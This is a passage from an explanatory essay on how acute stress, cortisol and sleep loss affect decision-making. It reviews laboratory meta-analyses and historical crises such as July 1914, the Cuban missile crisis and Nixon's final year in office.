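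Meanwhile, a slower chain of signals from the brain prompts the adrenal glands to release cortisol, which peaks about 20 to 30 minutes after the stressful event, according to *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024). Cortisol does enter the brain. It acts on the prefrontal cortex, which people use to plan and to control their attention, the hippocampus, which is important for remembering events, and the amygdala, which responds to new or emotional things. Some of its effects are quick, but others depend on changes in gene activity and take longer to appear. A leader may therefore think differently an hour after bad news than in the first few minutes.

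*Hydrocortisone decreases metacognitive efficiency independent of perceived stress* describes the usual account, in which the prefrontal cortex loses some of its control under acute stress while the amygdala becomes more active. People then react more to whatever is most striking and plan less deliberately. This is useful for someone running from a fire, but less useful for a leader when the most striking issue is not the most important one.

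It is uncertain whether stress makes people fall back on habits. Shields (2016) cites research in which stressed volunteers relied more on habit and less on their goals, but Forbes and colleagues point to a 2023 replication that found no increase in habitual behavior.

### How large the effects are

Researchers have a few standard ways of causing stress in the laboratory. In the Trier Social Stress Test, a volunteer spends five minutes preparing a speech, five minutes delivering it as if in a job interview, and five minutes doing mental arithmetic, such as repeatedly subtracting 13 from 1,022. Two people in lab coats watch the speech and the arithmetic without showing any reaction. In the cold pressor test, the volunteer holds a hand in nearly freezing water. Afterwards, the stressed volunteers and an unstressed comparison group take tests of executive functions, the mental abilities people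 use to hold information in mind, switch between ideas and stop unwanted responses.

Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, combined 51 such studies, which had 2,486 participants in total. A negative number in the table means stress made performance worse. The last column gives the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well.

| Ability | Example of a task | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
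|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Saying whether each letter matches one heard several letters earlier | −0.197 | −0.330 to −0.064 |
| Cognitive flexibility | Sorting cards by a rule that keeps changing | −0.300 | −0.577 to −0.023 |
| Cognitive inhibition | Ignoring distracting information | −0.208 | −0.379 to −0.035 |
| Response inhibition | Stopping a key press when a signal appears | +0.296 | 0.018 to 0.573 |

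An effect size here is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so an effect of −0.197 on that scale would be a loss of about three points. If the working memory scores of stressed and unstressed people formed two bell curves, the curves would overlap by about 92%. In a random pair with one person from each group, the unstressed person would have the better working memory about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if stress had no effect.

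This effect is small and would be very hard to see in one person's behavior. Stress reduced working memory more, by 0.303, in demanding tasks that pushed people toward the limit of what they could hold in mind, and had no clear effect (−0.049) in easier ones. For demanding tasks in the most tightly controlled studies, Shields and colleagues estimate an effect of −0.519, which would put the average stressed person at about the 30th percentile of unstressed people. A crisis that forces a leader to keep track of several governments, deadlines and military movements is probably closer to the demanding tasks. But unlike the volunteers, a leader can write things down and ask an aide.

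Cortisol does not explain these results on its own, so a doctor could not judge how clearly a leader was thinking by measuring it. When researchers gave people cortisol without stressing them, their executive functions did not change overall (an effect of 0.030), whereas stress impaired them by 0.151. Yet even 10 mg, a small dose for such experiments, raises cortisol in the blood four to five times as much as stress does. Cortisol by itself impairs working memory at first and improves it after about an hour, but the harm from stress grew over time. Shields and colleagues suggest that inflammation may contribute, because the molecules that cause it peak later than cortisol and impair working memory. *Heightened SAM- and HPA-axis activity during acute stress impairs decision-making* (van Herk, Schilder and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 articles and found that both the fast adrenaline system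 and the slower cortisol system mostly impair the processes behind decisions.

Extra cortisol may still make mistakes harder to notice. In the hydrocortisone study, the drug (cortisol under its medical name) reduced "metacognitive efficiency", which is how well people's confidence tracks whether they are right. A leader with the same problem might choose as well as usual but be worse at knowing when to ask for a second opinion.

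### The dispute over self-restraint

The most surprising result in the table is that stress seemed to help people stop themselves from acting. Shields and colleagues think this makes biological sense, because an animal that is fighting or fleeing needs precise control of its movements even if its thinking becomes cruder. The result comes from only six studies, and other researchers have challenged it, so it offers little reassurance that a frightened president would be better at holding back an order.

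Roos and colleagues published a critique in 2017, and Shields and Yonelinas replied with new calculations in *Balancing precision with inclusivity in meta-analyses*. Roos and colleagues objected to combining very different tasks. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the ink color of a word that spells a different color, which arguably tests attention rather than the ability to stop an action. Without the Stroop studies, the benefit fell from 0.296 to 0.193 and was no longer statistically significant, though only four studies remained. The critics also singled out the study with the largest sample and the largest benefit. When Shields and Yonelinas removed it, the benefit fell to 0.198 but stayed significant.

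Roos and colleagues also objected that some of the studies had not shown a rise in cortisol, so the volunteers might not have been stressed. Shields and Yonelinas answered that some people release little extra cortisol even when stressed, and that studies with and without a confirmed rise gave similar results. Finally, the critics objected that stress procedures vary in length, which makes the delays before testing hard to compare. Shields and Yonelinas found that the harm to working memory still grew with time after they allowed for these differences, but they agreed that only an experiment that varied the delay could settle the question.

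The reply is convincing on working memory but weaker on response inhibition, where excluding either the Stroop task or a single study shrinks the benefit by about a third. Shields and Yonelinas also acknowledge that two experiments using the same stopping task had opposite results, and that their analysis does not explain why.

Dang (2017), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, a commentary with the same title as the meta-analysis, went further by reclassifying four of the studies. These used a task in which people press a key for every number except one. Shields and colleagues had counted it as a test of attention. When Dang counted it as a test of stopping, the benefit fell to 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. Shields (2017), in *Response*, defended the original choice. He cited earlier research showing that mistakes on this task come from lapses of attention,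 and noted that stress affected it much as it affected other attention tasks. The second argument is somewhat circular, because the tasks were classified in order to find out how stress affects each type. Shields still agreed with Dang that the effect of stress on inhibition is an open question.

The finding on cognitive flexibility also calls for caution because it rests on six studies and 280 people, and not all later experiments have supported it. In *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching*, stress briefly made it easier for people to switch between two kinds of eye movement. In the first experiment of *Flexible processing of distractor stimuli under stress*, stressed volunteers had higher blood pressure, cortisol and anxiety but adjusted their attention as well as unstressed volunteers. The finding that stress harms working memory has the strongest evidence of the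 four.

### Does moderate stress help?

Many people believe they work best under some pressure. Psychologists draw this as an upside-down U, in which performance rises with arousal to a peak and then declines. Mikneviciute and colleagues describe the same pattern for cortisol, with too little and too much both impairing thought. Shields, Rivers and Ramey (2019) note some evidence that mild stress is near the top of the curve. They add that most research on selective attention has used fairly severe stress, so it was unclear whether the milder stress of everyday life helps or harms attention.

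To test properly whether performance peaks at moderate stress, researchers need to compare at least three levels of stress on the same task. Most experiments compare only stressed and unstressed volunteers, so supporters of the theory can explain any result. They can say that volunteers who did better under stress had not yet reached the peak, and that those who did worse had passed it.

The downward side of the curve has better support. Shields and colleagues rated the severity of each study's stress from 0, for something like an upsetting video, to 4, for an hour as a mock prisoner of war or 90 minutes of severe cold. Each point added 0.129 standard deviations to the harm done to working memory, or about half a standard deviation across the full scale. But this estimate comes from a straight line fitted across different studies, and it does not show that performance peaks at a moderate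 level of stress.

*Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, a master's thesis by Tait (1986), tested the theory that people handle information most carefully under moderate stress. Tait collected questionnaires from executives at 263 manufacturing companies that had recently opened or expanded plants or were planning to. Only one of her four measures of care, the number of alternatives considered, followed a curve, and that weak result may have been due to chance. Two others rose steadily with stress. Stress may not have caused the increase, because an important decision can cause both more worry and more work.

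Real danger does not always impair thinking. In *Assessment of Changes in Executive Functions and Attention of Cadets*, military cadets did better on a test of searching and sequencing after a parachute jump than before it. Some of the gain could come from practice, since people usually improve the second time they take such a test. The cadets' tasks were also simpler than the ones stress tends to disrupt.

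How people see a situation may matter as much as how aroused they are. *Decisions Under Distress* distinguishes a "challenge" state, in which someone finds a situation demanding but feels able to cope, from a "threat" state, in which the demands seem too great. People in a challenge state tend to perform slightly better, so stress might affect two leaders with equally fast pulses quite differently. The inverted U is plausible as a rough description, but nobody knows how to tell where a particular leader is on it.

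### Choosing too early

In 1987 the psychologist Giora Keinan published an experiment that is closer to what leaders do than most memory tests are. Keinan asked 101 undergraduates, aged 20 to 40, to solve decision problems without a time limit on a computer that recorded which alternatives they examined. Some were under stress they could control, some were under stress they could not control, and the rest were under no stress.

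The stressed students were more likely to answer before considering all the alternatives (premature closure), and they looked through the alternatives less systematically. How students searched was related to how often they were right. Whether they could control the stress made no difference.

These students stopped early even though they had as much time as they wanted. Lack of time, the common explanation for leaders' hasty choices in a crisis, may therefore not be the only cause. Giving a frightened leader another day might not help unless someone also made sure that every option was considered.

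The experiment is limited because the computer supplied the alternatives, whereas a leader or an adviser has to think of them first. The students also had little reason to keep searching, unlike a president deciding on war. Tait's executives, who had real money at stake, did not become steadily less careful as stress rose. Still, the result fits the evidence on working memory, since someone who can hold fewer things in mind will find it harder to compare many options.

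### Risk and impatience

In a 2016 meta-analysis, Starcke and Brand found that stress affected decisions only in situations where chasing rewards and taking risks was a bad strategy. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* gives their two possible explanations. Stress may change the release of dopamine so that large, immediate rewards become more attractive and losses less noticeable. Or stressed people may choose unsystematically, without considering every option, as Keinan's students did.

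The effect of stress on risk-taking often disappears when the odds are clear. In *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making*, Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues (2016) tested 120 people on two days, with the cold pressor test or a harmless substitute before each session. They measured willingness to take risks, dislike of losses and consistency of choices separately. Stress did not change how people made risky choices about money.

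In some experiments, stress has even made people more cautious. In *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, volunteers chose between a certain win and a gamble with a 10%, 25% or 50% chance of winning, and they gambled less often after stress. The certain win also took less thought, according to the paper. If stress pushes people toward the easiest choice, it could make them cautious in one situation and reckless in another. In a military crisis, the easiest choice might be an attack that the generals have already planned.

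Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking the Link Between Hormonal Fluctuations and Risk-Taking*, combined 98 studies and found no link between cortisol and risk-taking (an effect of −0.04, based on 3,933 people). The sex hormones testosterone and estradiol had small positive effects of 0.22 and 0.20. These figures combine experiments with studies that only measured people's natural hormone levels, so they do not show that a hormone surge during a crisis would make someone take more risks.

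A less careful recent review is more negative. In *Current Evidence on the Effects of Stress and Glucocorticoids on Decision-Making*, Reynoso-Arellano, Liranzo-Soto and Marte-Santana (2025) classified the effect of stress as unfavorable in 69% of 26 studies. But they counted studies without weighing the size of the effects, and they combined studies of brief and long-term stress, and of people and animals. One of the studies was about mild oxygen shortage.

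Impatience is easier to measure. Psychologists ask people to choose between, say, €20 now and €40 in a month, then vary the amounts and delays. A standard formula describes how a reward loses value with time:

value now = amount / (1 + k × delay)

The number k is larger for impatient people. Someone who finds €20 now as good as €40 in a month has a k of 1 per month, and would value €40 in three months at €10 today. If stress made people short-sighted, it would raise k.

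Forbes and colleagues found no reliable sign that acute stress makes people more impatient in 11 experiments with 1,097 people. The average effect was −0.18, with negative numbers meaning more impatience, but the confidence interval ran from −0.57 to 0.20, which leaves room for a moderate harmful effect. Without one outlying study, the average was −0.03 and the interval narrowed to −0.17 to 0.11. An earlier meta-analysis had linked stress to a moderate or large increase in impatience, but many of its studies used questionnaires about stress in people's lives. Such studies cannot show that stress causes impatience, because poverty, for instance, can make people both stressed and in need of money now.

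These experiments are evidence against a popular explanation of bad crisis decisions, that pressure makes leaders choose a quick gain and ignore the long-term harm, but they do not rule it out. Forbes and colleagues note that no experiment in their analysis offered a reward connected to the source of the stress, whereas a leader facing a hostile parliament might want relief from the pressure itself.

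### Sleep loss

Crises also keep leaders awake. Sleep loss most reliably impairs attention. Tired people respond normally much of the time but sometimes miss something or react late, and these lapses become more frequent the longer they stay awake. Several nights of short sleep in a row also impair performance, and people often feel they have adapted while their performance is still getting worse.

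Sleep loss impairs some kinds of reasoning more than others. Someone who has missed a night's sleep can often still solve a logic problem, particularly an interesting one whose rules stay the same. But when the facts change, tired people tend to keep using a strategy that has stopped working, and they are slow to learn that a choice that used to bring good results now brings bad ones. They may also struggle to pick out the one important message among many new ones.

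This makes exhaustion hard for colleagues to detect. A tired prime minister could follow a briefing and ask sensible questions about it, yet fail to see that the morning's news had made last night's plan obsolete. Coffee and other stimulants may not solve the problem, because they restore alertness more dependably than flexible thinking. Waking a leader in the middle of the night creates another problem, because people are groggy and slow for a while after they wake, especially from deep sleep.

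Volunteers in sleep experiments know whether they have slept, and those who expect to do badly may try less hard. Drug trials can avoid this problem. Many sleep experiments also keep people up all night, whereas most leaders in a crisis get at least a few hours of sleep. The excitement of an emergency can hide sleepiness for a time, so leaders who feel awake may still be unable to revise a plan.

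### Do the results apply to leaders?

Most of the volunteers were young. In the 2016 meta-analysis, the average age was between 18 and 29 in all but three studies, two of which tested children and one older adults. In the experiments on impatience, average ages ran from about 19 to 28. Presidents and prime ministers are usually decades older. Many researchers expected stress to hurt older people more, because the brain regions that cortisol acts on change with age.

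Mikneviciute and colleagues found little sign of that. They collected 22 studies of healthy people with an average age of at least 60, and could calculate effects from 12 of them.

| Ability | Effect of stress in older adults | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Executive functions | +0.07 | −0.31 to 0.46 |
| Working memory | +0.16 | −0.01 to 0.33 |
| Memory for events | −0.26 | −0.44 to −0.08 |
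| Finding words quickly | −0.53 | −2.70 to 1.63 |

The working memory result is in the opposite direction from that in young adults, although it could be due to chance. Older brains may respond less to cortisol, and older people tend to manage their emotions better. The result for executive functions offers limited reassurance because its interval still includes a moderate loss. Few studies had tested whether stress makes older people less flexible or more distractible, either of which would matter a great deal in a crisis. The clearest harm was to memory for events, so an older leader under stress might reason well but forget part of a briefing. The estimate for finding words is too imprecise to be useful.

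Leaders may also feel less stress than a student would in their place. A sense of control tends to reduce the stress response, and people in high office have more control over their staff and schedules than most people. Many people who cannot bear pressure also leave politics before they reach the top. But a crisis takes away much of that control, so a leader who is calm in an ordinary week may not stay calm during an attack. In Keinan's experiment, being able to control the stress also did not make people search any better.

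Laboratory stress is also much milder and shorter than the stress of a real crisis. Ethics committees would not let researchers make volunteers believe that a mistake could kill thousands of people, and a speech in front of two strangers is over in minutes. Severe stress harmed working memory more than mild stress did, so the average effects may understate what happens in a national emergency. Long strain could also change how people respond to a sudden shock. *Perceived chronic stress influences the effect of acute stress on cognitive flexibility* reports that the effect of an acute stressor depends partly on how stressed people already felt in their daily lives. But leaders have far more practice than volunteers at making decisions under pressure, and they have advisers who can notice an option they have missed.

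The experiments are least informative about leaders who are already ill. Researchers often exclude volunteers who are sick or taking medication, because illness and drugs change the stress response. This makes the results easier to interpret but leaves out people like Eden and Kennedy. No experiment has exposed volunteers to weeks of real danger while they had a fever, slept too little and took a stimulant, and doing so would be unethical.

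## How stress narrows decisions in real crises

Political scientists cannot experiment on a cabinet that expects war within days, so they study what governments wrote and did in past crises, and sometimes ask volunteers to play leaders in a simulation. Their theories mostly predict that pressure narrows what leaders consider. The historical record supports this for some crises, especially July 1914, but in others governments under great strain searched more widely than usual.

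### What counts as a crisis

In *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, Charles Hermann (1969) defined a crisis as a situation that threatens a government's most important goals, leaves little time to respond before it changes, and takes the decision-makers by surprise. He treated threat, time and surprise as scales and expected governments to decide differently depending on the combination. The table shows the four high-threat combinations.

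| Type | Time | Expected? | How governments tend to decide | Hermann's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Short | No | A few top officials bypass normal procedures | Korea, 1950; Cuba, 1962 |
| Innovative | Long | No | Officials search hard and welcome new ideas | The end of British aid to Greece, 1947; Suez, 1956 |
| Reflexive | Short | Yes | Leaders carry out a prepared plan with small changes | The Berlin blockade, 1948 |
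| Deliberative | Long | Yes | Agencies bargain over rival proposals | American rearmament, 1950; the Berlin ultimatum, 1961 |

Hermann expected that officials in a crisis would first rely on loose comparisons with the past and on their existing beliefs about the opponent, because they would have no time to collect new information. They would then set personal quarrels aside because they felt they must agree. With so little information, they would be more likely to overreact or underreact. Afterwards they would remain anxious and work hard to win support for what they had done.

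By this definition, Suez was not a crisis for Britain, because Eden had three months to decide. He still ended up with a small circle of advisers and a bad plan, so a short deadline is not the only thing that narrows a government's choices.

Hermann offered these predictions as hypotheses and tested some of his ideas in a simulation. Margaret Hermann and Bruce Dayton studied 81 real cross-border crises in *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers* (2014). They found that how policymakers made decisions and managed a crisis depended partly on how urgent and surprising they thought the threat was. This supports sorting situations by how leaders perceive them, though not every prediction about what happens in each type.

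Other scholars leave surprise out of their definition of a crisis. In *The Crisis Approach*, Boin and 't Hart (2007) define a crisis as a combination of serious threat, time pressure and great uncertainty. Their definition has the advantage of covering dangers that a leader sees coming for months but still doesn't know how to handle. But Hermann and Dayton's results are a reason not to drop surprise altogether.

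### Hypervigilance

The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann published a theory in 1977 about what people do when every option looks dangerous. In their account, the response depends on how someone answers four questions:

1. Is it risky to carry on as before?
2. Is it risky to change course?
3. Is there any hope of finding something better?
4. Is there enough time to find it?

Someone who answers yes to all four tends to search carefully, which Janis and Mann called vigilance. A person who has lost hope of a better option tends to avoid the problem. They may put the decision off or resort to "bolstering", which means exaggerating the merits of one option and the faults of the others. Hypervigilance occurs when a person still hopes for a way out but believes time is running out. George (1986) reports in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making* that Janis described it as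 a panic-like state. The decision-maker searches frantically, keeps switching between options, and then "impulsively seizes on a hastily contrived solution" that promises immediate relief.

Bolstering and hypervigilance can both lead to premature closure, but hypervigilance looks more rushed. Eden did not rush into the agreement at Sèvres, so if stress affected that decision, bolstering is the likelier pattern.

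Keinan's experiment on premature closure is part of the laboratory evidence. In *Crisis Management*, a review of more than 100 studies for the US military, Shapiro and Gilbert (1975) concluded that people who feel more time pressure consider fewer alternatives, often decide before they need to and are more likely to choose wrongly. They counted a finding as well supported if at least two sound studies agreed and it either came from real decisions or struck them as "intuitively applicable". Relying on intuition here is generous, since it is uncertain whether students' behavior carries over to governments.

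Detailed histories of real crises are more encouraging. George cites studies of American, Israeli and Soviet decisions that found the quality of decision-making often improved or stayed acceptable in important respects. But the researchers had no direct measure of each leader's stress, so good decisions might mean that leaders can withstand severe stress, or that these leaders were only moderately stressed.

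Leaders under attack may also be more angry than afraid. In *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*, published in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, Daniel Post, Paul Slovic and Rose McDermott describe a survey that asked people to imagine a major military escalation against the United States. Of the military respondents, 89% expected to feel high levels of anger and 29% expected to feel high levels of fear. Earlier research links fear to caution and anger to risk-taking. But people are not very good at predicting their own emotions, and an officer may find it easier to admit to anger than to fear.

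### Threat rigidity

Janis and Mann started from the individual, while Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* that people, groups and whole organizations respond to threats in a similar way. When something vital is threatened, attention narrows, information comes through fewer channels, and control moves up the hierarchy into fewer hands. The organization then falls back on whatever it has practiced most. This works well when the threat is familiar, because the practiced response is probably right, but it can be disastrous when the threat is new.

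Staw and colleagues reviewed existing research, including experiments on stress and work on conformity in groups, and collected no new data. More than 40 years later, DeBode and Mazzei (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, still call for research on which threats make organizations rigid, under what conditions, and how the effect develops over time and across levels. The argument is weakest where it moves from people to organizations, because a minister's fear does not necessarily make the whole ministry rigid.

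But George notes that stress often leads organizations to search for more information and rely less on their routines, unless time is very short. Centralization can also help, because a president who takes control of a crisis can overrule a department that wants to follow a plan it prepared in advance.

### The messages of July 1914

The governments that went to war in 1914 later published thousands of their telegrams, letters and minutes, so researchers can follow the crisis almost hour by hour. It began on June 28, when an assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Many leaders expected it to pass. Winston Churchill, who ran the British navy, thought one night in July that it might blow over. Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany wrote on July 28 that there was no longer any reason for war, but a week later Europe's great powers were fighting.

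For *The 1914 Case*, Holsti (1965) analyzed documents from Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia. Coders looked for statements that treated time as a factor in decisions, and for statements about the choices open to the writer's own country, its allies and its enemies. Agreement between the coders was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. Holsti also studied the flow of messages.

He divided the documents into twelve periods with similar amounts of material and compared the periods up to July 28 with those from July 29 to August 4. His statistical test used only the order of the scores. It paired every early period with every late one and counted the pairs in which the early period scored higher. Six periods on each side would give 36 pairs. The count would then be about 18 if nothing had changed, and 0 if every late period scored higher than every early one.

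According to Holsti's later summary of the findings, which George quotes, the number of messages rose enormously as the crisis worsened. Time became a more prominent concern, and leaders concentrated on immediate consequences. They often ignored or rejected information that did not fit their expectations. They also saw fewer and fewer options for themselves and their allies, while believing that their enemies remained free to choose.

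That last belief let each side feel less responsible for what came next. Wilhelm told Tsar Nicholas II of Russia that it "still lies in your power" to avert the disaster. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, thought mediation could begin as soon as Germany would "press the button". According to a comment in the German files, Britain could calm everything at once by telling Russia and France that it would not help them.

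The leaders seem to have believed they were as helpless as they said. They could have had a reason to exaggerate, because a government that claims to have no choice puts pressure on its opponent to back down. Holsti checked for this by looking at documents meant only for each government's inner circle, and found much the same pattern.

It is less clear that stress made the leaders believe they had little time and few options. Holsti did not measure anyone's stress and used the date as a proxy for it. As armies mobilized, the time left for diplomacy was shrinking, so even a calm official would have mentioned time more often. The leaders' options were also shrinking, partly because of decisions their generals had made years before, and a leader who saw only one option may have been describing his army's plans correctly. The Russian staff had no plan for mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone.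 When Wilhelm asked at the last minute to attack only in the east, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, replied that "an army of a million cannot be improvised".

Holsti also cites the sociologist Theodore Abel, who argued in 1941 that governments decide on war by careful calculation, long before the fighting starts. If Abel was right, stress in the final week mattered little. His view is hard to reconcile with Wilhelm's relief on July 28 and his late attempt to change the plan, though other people in Berlin and Vienna had wanted a war for some time.

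The crisis fits the threat-rigidity thesis only in part. Leaders did ignore unwelcome information and fall back on rehearsed plans, but control did not simply move to the top. On August 1 Churchill ordered the navy to mobilize after the cabinet had refused to consent. While the German government was belatedly trying to restrain Austria-Hungary, Moltke urged Vienna to mobilize against Russia at once. The Russian foreign minister pushed the tsar into general mobilization, then told the army's chief of staff that he could now smash his telephone so that no counter-order could reach him.

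### Scoring how leaders reason

In *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises* (1977), Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock measured how leaders reasoned. Integrative complexity is the degree to which a statement recognizes more than one viewpoint and connects them. Coders score a passage from 1 to 7. A passage scores 1 if it contains a single viewpoint, 3 if it recognizes at least two, and 5 if it also explains how they are related. The highest scores go to passages that fit several such connections into a larger scheme.

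| Statement | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "They have moved troops to the border to humiliate us. We must answer with force, and there is nothing left to discuss." | 1 | One viewpoint and no qualification |
| "Their troops threaten us, but they may have moved them because they fear ours. If both armies pull back, each of us loses some readiness and gains some safety." | 5 | Two viewpoints, with a trade-off that connects them |

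The first sentence of the second statement would score 3 by itself, because it acknowledges the other side's fear but does not connect it to anything else. The score does not measure whether a statement is wise or true. A leader can give a subtle justification for a terrible policy, and a simple statement such as "we will not invade" may prevent a war.

Suedfeld and Tetlock scored the complexity of diplomatic messages and speeches from five crises. The crises of 1914 and of Korea in 1950 ended in war, while the Moroccan crisis of 1911, the Berlin blockade and the Cuban missile crisis ended peacefully. Complexity was lower in the crises that ended in war. It fell as the 1914 crisis approached its climax but rose in the Cuban missile crisis.

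Stress may have simplified the leaders' thinking and so made war more likely, but the decision to fight could equally have come first. Leaders who have decided on war no longer need to weigh the enemy's point of view, and they have good reason not to mention it while they rally their soldiers and allies. Leaders who are still bargaining have to discuss both sides' interests, because a settlement must satisfy both. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need private documents showing that complexity fell before the decision, but governments rarely record when they make up their minds. With only five crises, differences between the countries and periods could also account for much of the result.

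### The Cuban missile crisis

On October 16, 1962, John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The situation met all three parts of Hermann's definition. American officials thought they had to act before the missiles were ready to fire, because an attack after that might provoke a launch.

Kennedy kept the discovery secret for six days while a group of advisers, later known as ExComm, debated what to do. On the first day they mostly discussed air strikes, and Kennedy leaned toward one. The advisers then considered doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, an approach to Fidel Castro, a blockade and an invasion. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak more freely. At one stage the advisers split into groups, wrote rival plans and criticized each other's. Kennedy announced the blockade on October 22, and Khrushchev agreed to remove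 the missiles on October 28.

Robert Kennedy, who took part in the White House meetings on the Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that the group would have chosen a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours. He was defending his brother's record, but the tapes of the first day's meetings support his claim.

Strain also affected the advisers. Theodore Sorensen, one of Kennedy's closest aides, wrote of seeing "how brutally physical and mental fatigue can numb the good sense" of normally articulate men. Robert Kennedy recalled that the pressure brought out unexpected strengths in some people and overwhelmed others. In 1984 a former high official told George that two important members of the group, whom he did not name, had become passive and unable to do their jobs. Others noticed and took over their duties. George had only this one anonymous source, who spoke more than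 20 years after the event, but the account agrees with both memoirs.

The American and Soviet governments also understood each other better in 1962 than the governments of 1914 had. According to *Measuring Affect and Action in Inter National Reaction Models* (Holsti, Brody and North, 1964), each side perceived the other's actions fairly accurately and responded at a suitable level. When one tried to slow the escalation, the other generally recognized the attempt. In *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, Winter (2003) found that when British and German newspapers and diplomats reported each side's statements in 1914, they increasingly exaggerated the other side's desire for power and played down their own side's, which made the threat seem greater. American and Soviet newspapers in 1962 showed a contrasting pattern.

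Good procedure was only part of the explanation. Nuclear weapons made it obvious how destructive a war would be, which had not been obvious in 1914, and George considers the fear of nuclear war the main reason that the superpowers never fought. Only two leaders had to agree on a settlement, whereas in 1914 at least five governments did. Kennedy also had the advantage of having recently read Barbara Tuchman's history of how the 1914 war began.

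### When one person breaks down

Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli army's chief of staff, collapsed on May 23, 1967. Egypt had moved troops into the Sinai desert and announced it was closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Rabin had slept little, smoked constantly and begun to blame himself for leading the country into danger. A doctor sedated him, and the public heard that he had nicotine poisoning. George describes him as visibly overstressed or suffering from nicotine poisoning.

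Ezer Weizman, Rabin's deputy and the army's head of operations, stood in for him until he returned to work after about a day and a half. The cabinet had already decided to delay military action and send the foreign minister, Abba Eban, abroad to seek support. On May 28 it again decided to wait, and Israel did not attack until June 5. Rabin's absence therefore seems to have had little effect on the decision to go to war. Much of the story comes from Weizman, whose account appeared in 1974, when Rabin was competing to become prime minister. Rabin confirmed the collapse in his memoirs five years later.

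The evidence about Joseph Stalin is more contested. In 1956 Khrushchev claimed that Stalin gave up after Germany invaded the Soviet Union on June 22, 1941, and that for a long time he did not direct the war. In 1986 George accepted that Stalin had evidently suffered a temporary depression. The visitors' log from Stalin's Kremlin office, which historians gained access to a few years later, shows that he steadily received officials and generals from the first morning of the invasion until June 28. It has no entries for June 29 and 30, just after the Germans had taken Minsk.

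If Stalin broke down, it was for about two days, a week after the invasion. Anastas Mikoyan, a member of the leadership, recalled that when he and colleagues went to Stalin's country house on June 30, Stalin was withdrawn and seemed afraid that they had come to arrest him. Some historians suspect that Stalin was testing their loyalty. An empty office log isn't proof either way, since he could have been working elsewhere.

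The Soviet government kept functioning in the meantime. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, had announced the invasion on the radio, and within days the government had set up a military headquarters and a council to evacuate factories. On June 30 Stalin's colleagues proposed a small committee with complete power over the war effort and asked him to lead it. Although the plan was their own, they did not try to govern without him, whereas in Israel a deputy could routinely take over from an exhausted general.

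### What helps groups withstand stress

Time helps most when a group uses it to examine more options. ExComm did so during its six days of secrecy, while Eden's government spent much of its three months preparing an invasion. Shapiro and Gilbert recommend that governments recognize a crisis early, do everything possible to extend the deadline, and set up procedures that correct for a poor search for options.

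Secrecy can give leaders that time, but it also removes critics. George warns that the more secret a plan is, the less likely anyone outside the responsible department is to examine it closely. Kennedy offset this by sharing the secret with people who disagreed, while Eden kept it from most of his ambassadors and Foreign Office experts.

Prepared plans are useful if leaders can stop them. In April 1948 General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Germany, proposed an airlift in case the Soviet Union cut off Berlin. When the Soviets did so in June, Clay could ask for flights to begin the next day, and Washington had another month to decide whether to continue them. The mobilization plans of 1914 allowed no such pause, and the Russian general in charge of mobilization said there was "no going back" once it started. George adds that organizations are more likely to apply their plans mechanically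 when crises are frequent and leave little time to adapt.

Shapiro and Gilbert found that established groups handle crises better than groups assembled for the occasion. ExComm looks like an exception, although many of its members had worked together for nearly two years. Janis argued, however, that close-knit groups are prone to "groupthink", in which members protect their confidence and unity by not testing whether a policy makes sense. Participants said President Lyndon Johnson's advisers on the Vietnam War behaved like an embattled unit that shielded itself from critics.

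Appointing someone to argue against the majority is a common remedy, but George doubts that it has worked well in foreign policy. A group can listen politely to its official critic without changing its plans. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) recommends crew resource management, airline training that teaches junior crew members to speak up and captains to listen. In *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, Pogrebna and Paul (2026) describe a workshop on nuclear crises whose participants said that hierarchical cultures can silence dissent and that confident speakers often influenced decisions more than data did. These were impressions from a simulation and were not measured.

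Adding options does not always improve a decision. Post, Slovic and McDermott report an experiment in which people chose between continuing a ground war that the United States expected to win and ending it quickly with a nuclear weapon. When the researchers offered a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians in addition to one that would kill two million, more people were willing to use a nuclear weapon. The smaller strike looked moderate by comparison. Post and colleagues therefore want advisers to present nuclear options alongside conventional ones and the option of not responding.

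Groups can also make up for a member who breaks down, if they notice and have someone to take over. Colleagues could see that Rabin and the two ExComm members were unable to work. George considered less visible effects of stress more insidious, as when an official stops taking in new information but still attends every meeting. He recommended better medical support for senior policymakers, including help in avoiding exhaustion and advice on using sleeping pills and amphetamines during a long crisis.

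## Nixon in 1973 and 1974

During Richard Nixon's last year as US president, senior officials sometimes worked around him because they did not trust him to make decisions. The Watergate scandal was destroying his presidency. It began in June 1972, when burglars working for his reelection campaign broke into the Democratic Party's headquarters, and it grew as investigators uncovered his part in the cover-up. He slept badly and reportedly drank heavily.

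The evidence for October 1973 is unusually good. Henry Kissinger, then both secretary of state and national security adviser, had secretaries record his telephone calls or take them down in shorthand, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Kissinger tapes reveal Nixon drunk during crisis*. The evidence is much thinner for August 1974, when the defense secretary supposedly told commanders to check with him before obeying the White House.

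### Alcohol, sleeping pills and fatigue

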